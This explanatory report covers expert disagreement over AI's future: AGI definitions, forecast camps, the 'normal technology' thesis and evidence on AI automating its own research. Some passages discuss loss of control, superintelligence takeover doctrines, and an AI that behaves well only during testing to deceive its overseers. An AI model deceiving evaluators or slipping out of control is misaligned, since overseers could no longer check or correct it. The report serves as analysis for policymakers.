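# Expert disagreement about where AI is heading, and how policymakers respond

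## What the disagreement is about

Experts disagree about where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading. Some expect it to remain a tool that businesses adopt over decades, as they did electricity. Others think AI systems will soon do most of the work of building better AI systems, after which progress could become very fast. The two camps give governments different advice, and governments have to act before anyone knows which is right. The camps disagree partly about facts and partly because people use the same words to mean different things.

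Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units. A training program adjusts the strengths of the connections ("weights") until the network does well on its examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers build these systems in stages. During pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then refines the model, for example by rewarding correct answers to problems in mathematics and programming. Developers also build software that lets the finished model browse the web, run programs and keep notes. A system that plans and acts with such tools is called an "agent." For about a decade, most gains came from larger training runs. Since early 2025, more of them have come from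 post-training and from using extra computing power ("compute") while the model is in use, so that it can work through problems step by step.

In March 2024 the best model from the AI company Anthropic could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later the figure was 12 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), and a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached at least 16 hours, about the longest the testing organization METR could then measure. (METR counts a task length as within reach when the model succeeds half the time.) Stronger models have come out since, but they still fall short on ordinary office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models the jobs that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as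 they would a colleague's. The two best models averaged 65 percent. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### Good's machine and the terms that came after it

The idea that AI might build better AI predates today's systems. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1965) wrote that human survival depends on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would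 never need to invent anything again, Good argued, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations often leave out that condition, though Gizmodo includes it.

An earlier version, in Good's *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), had a lower threshold. There, the explosion begins once a machine is "good enough" to work on the design of a better one, and it could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race.

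The 1965 version of the argument depends heavily on its definition. Good starts from a machine that already beats everyone at everything and leaves open how anyone would get that far. He also doesn't specify how quickly machines would design better machines. Progress could be slow if each new machine is harder to design than the last, or if the designers have to wait for chips and experiments. Good was wrong about timing, since he thought the machine would more likely than not arrive before 2000. His guess that it would be built with "vast artificial neural circuitry" has held up much better.

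Most writers now use **superintelligence** for what Good called ultraintelligence: AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. **Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is a lower bar, and its definition is much less settled. In this report, AGI means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, which is close to the wording in OpenAI's founding charter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition and lists several alternatives. (It is a review written for RAND, an American research organization. Language models drafted most of the prose, and the researchers directed and checked it.) One alternative compares a system with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, including reasoning and memory. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, scored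 57 percent on that comparison.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) requires AGI only to match most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do on a computer. This standard leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. Mollick judges Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI, or "jagged" AGI, because it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. Whether AGI is here, nearly here or some way off therefore depends partly on the test used. Survey answers also depend on wording. In one survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor."

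**Automated AI research** means AI systems doing some or all of the work of designing, training and testing new AI systems. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's model research and development. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. About 90 percent of the work involves "collaboration," in which Claude does large chunks under close human direction. Claude was not yet working with complete autonomy.

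**Recursive self-improvement** is a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. Anthropic uses the term only for the extreme case, a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. Other companies count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, according to the Associated Press' *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). A company could therefore truthfully claim or deny recursive self-improvement, depending on the definition. The weaker form has existed for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, was referring to the autonomous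 version when he called it "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity."

### Capability, deployment and transformation

A forecast about AI can answer any of three questions, and people often run them together. Sarma and colleagues keep them apart:

- *Capability*: when does a system that can do the thing first exist? This probably happens inside the company that built it, and outsiders may find it hard to verify.
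- *Deployment*: when do widely used products and workflows include that ability?
- *Transformation*: when does the ability begin to have measurable effects, at a significant scale, on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states?

Suppose a computer scientist and an economist both expect the first AGI in 2030, and a journalist asks each of them when AI will change everything. The computer scientist, thinking of the system itself, says 2030. The economist, thinking of wages and employment, expects no large change until 2045. Both could be right, even though their answers are 15 years apart. Sarma and colleagues use the same dates and add that computer scientists typically forecast capability, while economists typically forecast economic change.

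Experts disagree about how long AI will take to raise productivity across the economy. After American factories began to adopt electricity, two to four decades passed before productivity rose across whole sectors, and the view of AI as a "normal technology" relies heavily on such precedents. But software spreads faster than wiring. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable AI system might also help firms install it, which an electric motor could not do. However, the number of people who have tried a product is little indication of how far firms have reorganized their work around it.

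Clarifying the definitions removes only some of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organization and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

### Two ways of sorting the experts

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) sorts experts by the outcome they expect. Its authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and at Conjecture, an AI company. Under the *dominance doctrine*, whoever builds superintelligence first gains so large a military and economic lead that it can easily disarm every rival. Under the *extinction doctrine*, humanity loses control of superintelligence and then dies out or permanently loses power over its own future. Believers in the two doctrines make mostly the same forecast, that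 superintelligence may well arrive soon and that automating AI research with AI will speed its arrival. They disagree about whether the operators can keep such a system under control.

The *replacement doctrine* is a looser set of views. Its holders expect AI to take over some or most of the tasks that people now do, perhaps nearly all paid work. They also expect separate states and a recognizable economy to survive, with people still taking part in the economy, even if only as owners and consumers. They disagree about whether to welcome this outcome.

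RAND's classification starts with what experts think AI progress depends on. *Scaling maximalists* expect more compute, applied to roughly today's designs and aided by AI-assisted research, to produce AGI within a few years. *Paradigm shift advocates* think the present approach also needs new ideas, though they differ on how radical those must be. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world and cannot plan. *Economic skeptics* may accept an early date for AGI but doubt that it will change the economy quickly, because firms must reorganize, regulators must give approval, and workers or voters may resist.

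The table lists the timing and policy that Sarma and colleagues associate with each type. The last column matches the types with the doctrines, based where possible on people and works that appear in both papers.

| RAND's type | Expected timing | Policy that follows | Doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s | Urgent spending on safety; preparation for rapid change | All three |
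| Paradigm shift advocate, nearer end | AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s | Steady building of capacity; watching key indicators | Mostly replacement (LeCun) |
| Paradigm shift advocate, skeptical end | AGI in the 2050s or later | Rules for narrow AI; avoiding the cost of overpreparation | Mostly replacement (Gary Marcus) |
| Economic skeptic | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later | Labor policy that reacts to observed effects | Replacement |

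The two schemes agree about the people who expect slow change, nearly all of whom Amadori and colleagues place under replacement, but they group those who expect fast change differently. RAND's examples of scaling maximalism include the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, the scenario *AI 2027*, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amadori and colleagues treat Aschenbrenner as a clear case of dominance and draw on *AI 2027* for extinction. They place Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* under replacement, along with the writing of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because both men describe AI doing most jobs without overturning the economic and political order.

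Even that is a rough fit. The same paper cites Amodei on the need for democracies to stay ahead in AI, which is a dominance theme. It also lists his estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe, which includes misuse, among the figures for extinction. Amadori and colleagues concede that the categories overlap and that many experts hedge.

An official therefore cannot tell how soon an adviser expects large changes from knowing only that the adviser holds the replacement doctrine. If the adviser is known to be a scaling maximalist, the official knows the expected date but not whether the adviser wants to win a race or stop one.

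### Why the description matters to an official

A *framing* is a way of describing an issue that makes some features stand out and some responses seem natural. Two framings of the same thing can both be accurate and still suggest different policies. For example, Claude is both a product that companies buy to get work done and a system that leads about a quarter of the research on its own successor. A minister who hears about "a business tool" will want to know which firms use it, whether small ones are falling behind and what training workers need, and the natural policies are help with adoption and skills programs. If the same minister hears about "a self-improving system," they will ask who checks it, how fast it is changing and who could stop it. The natural policies are then licensing, monitoring and limits on development.

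The choice of description also affects which evidence policymakers consider. Calling AI "a business tool" draws attention to deployment and therefore to adoption statistics, which don't measure abilities that exist only in a laboratory. Calling it "a self-improving system" draws attention to capability, and an official who thinks only about capability could license every leading developer and still overlook the bookkeepers who need retraining. Sarma and colleagues suggest matching the evidence to the policy. Safety and security measures should follow capability, because a dangerous ability can matter before anyone sells it, while labor and education policy can follow economic effects, which leave more time to observe and adjust.

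Sarma and colleagues report that participants' policy recommendations in 2024 wargames varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they believed they had. This is some direct evidence that definitions affect policy advice, but it is weaker evidence about what real governments do, because participants did not have to fund their recommendations or answer to voters.

Disagreement between governments could itself be dangerous. Amadori and colleagues warn that a country that believes in the dominance doctrine might take extreme measures to keep others from building advanced AI, and that a country that sees only ordinary commercial competition might regard those measures as unnecessary and provocative.

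## The case that AI will remain a tool that spreads gradually

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform society on a similar scale over decades. They describe AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs.

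Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to arrive slowly even if the models improve quickly. In a 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they warned that readers won over by the disappointing release of GPT-5 might have misunderstood the thesis. Most laboratory news, good or bad, has little bearing on it, and even a breakthrough wouldn't count against it. Rapid adoption in work where mistakes can do serious harm would be much stronger evidence against it, and Narayanan and Kapoor name the adoption rate as a key measure to watch.

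### Four stages between a model and its effects

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan separates four stages that people often lump together as "AI progress." The table's examples come from the slides, and its limits from the essay and the guide.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas; computing power is expensive |
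| Products | An AI code editor | Models are capable but unreliable; much of what firms know is unwritten |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People must learn what the tool does well and change their habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Organizations and laws must change, often together |

Self-driving cars show the difference between the first two stages. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving lets them use harder roads, where developers can collect better data. But that loop took more than two decades, because developers could expand each round only as far as safety allowed.

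*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is the main reply, and comes from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. It points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours. On this account, the two decades of work on self-driving cars reflect how poorly past systems learned from data, which could improve. This is a good answer about how fast cars can learn, but it is weaker on how fast they can be proven safe. Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly one per 100 million miles driven, so a regulator needs an enormous number of miles to tell whether a car is safer than a human driver, however quickly the car learned.

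Reliability may be the more general obstacle. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) describes an agent that scores 70 percent. If it succeeds at the same 70 tasks out of 100 every time, a firm could safely give it those tasks. But if it has a 30 percent chance of failing at any task, it would complete five in a row only about one time in six. None of the agent benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined distinguished between these two cases.

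The team therefore measured consistency separately, along with how well agents cope with small changes, whether they can tell when they have failed, and how much damage their failures do. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can be general-purpose, automated or trusted with high stakes, but only two of these at once.

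The AI Futures Project also disputes the last two stages. Narayanan and Kapoor cite hospital software and criminal risk scores, where old statistical methods have survived for decades. The project replies that the buyers of these systems are the most cautious, and that individuals often start using AI before their institutions adopt it. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that having used a tool is weak evidence of how much work it does.

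A more damaging objection comes from the AI Futures Project, which thinks the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and militaries. An AI company is lightly regulated, understands the product and can use a new model before anyone else. Little of what slows adoption in a hospital applies there. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better methods in a laboratory bring neither benefits nor harm until someone deploys them. Their argument therefore gives reason to expect the economy to change slowly, but much less reason to expect slow progress inside a laboratory.

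### Electricity, and software that helps install itself

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years afterwards. Factory owners who switched from steam gained little at first, because many kept the shafts and belts that ran through the whole building and only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor.

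The large gains from electricity came when owners redesigned factories around the flow of production. This required new buildings, more autonomy for workers, and different hiring and training, and industries had to experiment to find what worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same course, with reorganization taking decades after the technology arrives.

Part of that delay probably won't recur with AI. Firms don't have to rebuild their premises to use a language model, and AI can write much of the code that connects it to their existing systems. It might also learn some of what a firm's workers know but haven't written down. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) suggests paying people to record themselves doing the work, then training the next model on the recordings.

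Testing and coordination also cause delays. Narayanan notes that a new medical treatment can require trials with thousands of patients over 10 to 15 years. A smarter drug designer doesn't make the patients respond sooner. American air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, despite its obvious drawbacks, because replacing it requires many organizations to act together. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent systems to help with these delays too, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. That assumes that such systems will exist and that officials will go along with them.

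Software development is the best available test of the view that AI will spread gradually, because programmers adopted AI early and they produce the software needed to deploy it. Narayanan divides their work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product the firm can answer for. Writing and debugging was perhaps a third of the job. If AI made that third instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, a project would still take two-thirds as long. Narayanan thinks the other two parts may be growing.

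The arithmetic holds only while people do the other two-thirds of the work. theahura sees no reason why AI couldn't also learn to take requirements from customers or manage other AI systems, and thinks the only fundamental disagreement left is whether it can. If AI eventually has the full range of human abilities, the bottleneck will be people's permission rather than their skills. Installation wasn't yet automatic in 2025, when OpenAI was sending its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere.

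The argument from history also has a gap, because a technology could start out like earlier ones and later behave quite differently. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. Electricity is good evidence that organizations take a long time to reorganize, and that early disappointment doesn't mean a technology has failed. But the 40-year figure is for electric motors, and nothing in the argument shows that AI must take as long.

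### Capability, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor think machines and people should be compared by power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than by intelligence, as in most arguments for superintelligence. People today have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools have given them vastly more power. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think the relevant comparison is between AI acting alone and people who use AI.

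They expect AI to far outperform trained people in only a few areas, such as chess, where speed matters a lot. In many others, they think trained people are already close to the best possible performance, because chance limits how well anyone can do. They make two predictions that events could prove wrong: AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

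The persuasion forecast is narrower than it looks. People give up nothing by changing an opinion, and they often donate to charity willingly, so a chatbot could excel at persuading them to do both without proving the forecast wrong. Such a chatbot could still do a good deal of harm, since most propaganda is meant only to change what people believe or how they vote.

The AI Futures Project regards the attack on the concept of "intelligence" as wordplay. The same reasoning would imply that no machine is larger than a human, since size might mean height, weight or volume, yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger. Close comparisons may have no clear answer, but a large enough difference is clear without a precise scale. This reply shows that the concept of superintelligence makes sense, but it leaves open how much power a superintelligent system would have.

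Narayanan and Kapoor describe the path to disaster in two steps: AI becomes more capable and so gains power, and people then lose control of it. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can block the first step, so they try to give AI safe goals ("alignment"). Narayanan and Kapoor would rather block the first step, with methods that engineers already use:

- giving a system access only to what its task requires ("least privilege");
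- stopping it automatically when it crosses a set limit;
- making its actions reversible;
- auditing it before use and monitoring it afterwards.

They don't want a person to approve every action, because the person would soon become a rubber stamp.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars as a case where the market rewarded caution. Waymo was cautious and prospered, while Cruise lost its license after a more aggressive rollout and Uber sold its self-driving unit. But they also note that social media companies competed to make their feeds more compelling and the market didn't punish them, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a product. The market will reward caution in some uses of AI but not in others.

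The argument is weakest on deception. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it steals them, its owner shuts it down, so a system that takes orders too literally is never trusted with an important decision. But a system that behaves well only during testing would not be caught this way. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem, and note that developers can inspect a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect lying, and keep defenses outside the model. These measures help, but the claim that ordinary means are enough then depends on detection keeping pace with deception.

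### Resilience instead of restriction

*Resilience* is the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups, three of which they consider worthwhile however AI develops. These three involve protecting institutions such as a free press, increasing technical expertise in government, and building practical defenses such as early warning systems and whistleblower protections.

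The fourth group includes competition among developers and the open release of models. These would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course is difficult, though, because a government that stops future releases still can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

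"AI as Normal Technology" rejects *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licenses or bans on open models. The paper argues that the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread, and that falling costs would force governments to adopt ever harsher controls. It also argues that restrictions would leave society dependent on a few companies, so one flaw in their models could affect everyone.

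In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their account of AI's effect on jobs but thinks the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons justifies extraordinary measures. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking.

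They also concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to adopt AI. Slow diffusion therefore doesn't protect against misuse, and their case on safety depends on defenders benefiting from AI at least as much as attackers do. Their precedent is software that finds security flaws automatically. It has outperformed people for years and anyone can download it, yet it became a core defensive tool. The transition was rough, though, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time.

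Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that restrictions would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most. They treat this as a reason to invest in defense, though they accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time. They acknowledge that their plan has a practical weakness. Resilience requires legislatures, agencies, utilities and hospitals to act together, and the American federal government is not known for coordinating such efforts well. Restricting five companies might be the worse policy in theory but the one a government can carry out.

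### Whether present methods will stall

Some skeptics make the separate claim that today's methods can't reach human-level AI. Yann LeCun bases his argument on the fact that language models produce text one small piece, or "token," at a time. If each token has an independent probability *e* of introducing an error that the model can't undo, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an average of one such error per thousand tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 percent chance of being right, and one of 5,000 tokens has less than a 1 percent chance.

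LeCun proposes instead a system that learns how the world works, largely from video, and predicts the results of its actions before choosing one. He left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, a company based on that idea.

In a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data but fail unpredictably on others, and that making them larger wouldn't fix this. His remedy is to combine them with symbolic software, which follows explicit rules. In September 2025, after the release of GPT-5, he was still arguing that larger language models wouldn't lead to AGI.

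A mathematical result from 2026 counts against the strong form of both arguments. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts how, in November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof first ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. If each line had a one in a thousand chance of containing an uncorrectable error, the chance of writing even the short version correctly would be about 1 in 10^33. LeCun's formula fails here because the errors can be corrected. When Lean rejects a bad step, the model tries again.

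Marcus could claim some credit, since a neural network working with a proof checker is the sort of hybrid he recommends. But companies reached it by building on language models rather than abandoning them. Narayanan said in his July keynote that language models were nowhere close to the great "Eureka moments" of human science, apart from a few possible exceptions in narrow areas. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hard to count as one of those exceptions. It does fit well with his more general rule that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer.

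The rapid growth in the length of programming tasks that models can complete is also hard to reconcile with the claim that AI progress hit a wall in 2022. But that measure requires models to succeed only half the time, so it doesn't show that they are reliable, and the newest models still fall short on ordinary office work. Neither proofs nor programs test LeCun's claim about the physical world, so this evidence doesn't refute it.

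Sarma and colleagues suggest that the slower forecasts will need revising when AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure for the research that Claude "leads" is 26 percent, about halfway to the second threshold if supervised work counts.

### Two objections to the idea of self-improvement

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor. In a 2025 paper, he calls AGI an illusion that distorts governance. He traces the illusion to three mistakes: people imagine that a machine's intelligence can be unlimited in scope, credit machines with human motives such as self-preservation, and assume that superior calculation brings power over physical resources and institutions. In his view, officials who prepare for an all-powerful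 machine neglect the specific uses of AI that existing law could govern.

The third point is the strongest, and it is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power. The first is less convincing now that one family of models can prove theorems, write software and do a fair share of office work. The second doesn't directly address self-improvement, because a company can use AI to design better AI whether or not the system wants anything. A regulator also doesn't have to define "general" intelligence before testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

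*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that the "self" being improved is a set of separately automated parts. Much recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from a process in which a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Each task automated this way needs a signal that can replace human judgment, and Salvaggio argues that current models can't generate equally good signals for all the tasks involved in designing an AI system. Salvaggio adds that many copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas.

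The main evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the research questions from unpublished papers submitted to a leading conference, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at the research. They didn't use feedback well or recognize when an approach had failed and they should start again. The design closely resembles a project that Narayanan described in July, so the two critics may be relying on the same study.

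It is good evidence about the models of that summer, but newer ones may do better. The feedback comparison is less convincing, because AI companies add new data, run experiments and keep people involved rather than leaving their systems to improve in isolation. The "self" that improves could therefore be a whole company. Self-improvement could also matter even if it only affected some abilities. Narayanan thinks AI might greatly improve the speed and efficiency of AI systems, since both are easy to measure, while creativity lags behind.

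### What Narayanan and Kapoor have changed

Narayanan and Kapoor's largest revision concerns AI self-improvement. In September 2025, they wrote that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to it, and that the Narayanan-Kapoor framework would hold even if it happened. By July 2026, Narayanan was calling it "achievable in the lab" and describing the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, which self-improvement might cause.

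Some of this is a matter of definition. Narayanan notes that the term could cover anything from automatically testing small design changes to replacing the worldwide community of AI researchers, and says that even success would not automatically lead to humanlike AI, economic transformation or superintelligence. But "unless and until" sets a real condition that the 2025 guide didn't include. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organization called STABL and listed the prospects of self-improvement among the matters on which society needs evidence.

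Narayanan still expects AI to take a couple of decades to transform the economy. He now argues that today's models would eventually do so even if they never improved, as people remove the obstacles to using them. In that sense, he agrees with those who say AGI is already here. Kapoor and colleagues still expect human and organizational change to set the pace and call resilience the most neglected defense.

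Narayanan and Kapoor have moved a little toward their critics on policy. In 2025 they listed export controls on chips among the nonproliferation measures that governments should reject. In 2026 they called the American controls "a modest intervention" about which reasonable people can disagree, though they doubted that the controls keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

They also sound less sure that the market will keep people in charge. The original essay predicted that it mostly would, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. In July, Narayanan discussed a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people. He called it dystopian whether or not the systems are aligned, and said preventing it would take policy, politics and a lot of hard work.

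## The case that AI is close to improving itself

People who think AI is close to improving itself can accept most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about hospitals and air traffic control, because their own argument concerns one unusual industry, AI research. The work happens on computers, much of it produces scores that a program can check, and the companies doing it have the best AI systems before anyone else. If AI takes over part of the research, the next model should arrive sooner and be able to take over more. Anthony Aguirre told the Associated Press that the process speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works so much faster than people.

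The strongest version of the argument requires AI to be good at routine research, not to have brilliant ideas. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote *When AI builds itself* for Anthropic in June 2026, point out that ideas as important as the transformer (the design behind today's language models) arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, fix whatever breaks and repeat the process, and AI is now good at that kind of work. If choosing what to work on took 5 percent of researchers' time and AI did the rest instantly, the same people could direct 20 times as much research. The real gain would be smaller, because experiments take time and computing power, but it wouldn't depend on AI learning to choose good problems, which Favaro and Clark think it may also do.

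### From writing code to directing research

On this view, AI takes over AI research in stages. It first writes the code, then runs the experiments, then chooses which experiments to run, and finally sets the research goals.

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had quadrupled their output. Anthropic thinks this estimate is somewhat high too.

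Forecasters disagree about how much such a gain would speed up AI progress as a whole. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that the pace of progress would double if researchers worked about five times faster. Anthropic thinks doubling it would take roughly ten times the uplift the company observes.

Outsiders can see some signs of automated coding. Models now get nearly full marks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software. GitHub, where programmers build much of the world's software, received about a billion code submissions in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026.

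The next stage is running experiments, and people who hold this view think AI can already do this when a person sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. The best model averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025 and a 52-fold speedup by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The 52-fold figure partly reflects how inefficient the starting code was, so real training runs are unlikely to speed up that much. The comparisons between models and with people are more informative. Outsiders can look for the same ability in tests such as CORE-Bench, in which models try to reproduce the results of published papers. Success rates on it rose over 15 months from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly 100 percent.

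OpenAI makes a similar claim about its own systems. In *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, it announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern." By this it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

There is less evidence that AI can choose experiments. In April 2026, Anthropic reported on AI agents that studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of zero meant the stronger model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 in a week. The agents reached 97 after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people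 had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. If AI reached this stage, outsiders would see more published research in which people supply only the question and the test.

Anthropic also tested research judgment. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51 percent of the time, and those of the best April 2026 model 64 percent of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The test shows that models are improving, but that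 a good researcher's judgment is still usually better.

No leading company says that AI directs its research. OpenAI's staff still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, and Globaia summarized METR's investigation inside Anthropic this autumn as finding AI "assisted not yet autonomous." In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told a US Senate subcommittee that researchers today are like managers with AI employees, and that in the last stage they would become more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI. Outsiders might notice very little until a much stronger model came out. The best clue would be a company whose progress depended only on how much computing power it had, and no longer on how many good researchers it employed.

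Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's research as of August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages and sorted them into categories, with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's share on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Because Claude was rating Claude's work, generous ratings would inflate the 26 percent figure. They are less likely to explain the rise since February, provided that Anthropic applied the same standard in both months.

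### When they expect it

The best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a detailed story of one way AI could develop, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the summary in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), AI agents become better than people at virtually every task within two years, while the United States and China race, spy on each other's companies and arm themselves. In the scenario, AI progress is continuous but accelerates sharply around the time AI takes over AI research, so only months separate a very good programming assistant from superintelligence.

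Even Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought 2027 was on the early side. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median date for "strong AGI" (the date by which he thought it was as likely as not to have arrived) was 2028. Two of his co-authors, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, both gave 2031. By November 2025, the medians had moved to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. These figures come from an article that the two camps wrote together, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply.

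*AI 2027* later judged that events were moving at about 65 percent of its scenario's pace. An article in the newsletter Second Thoughts argued that the most important part, the uplift AI gives to AI research, was further behind. By *AI 2027*'s own estimate, that uplift was only 17 percent of what it had predicted.

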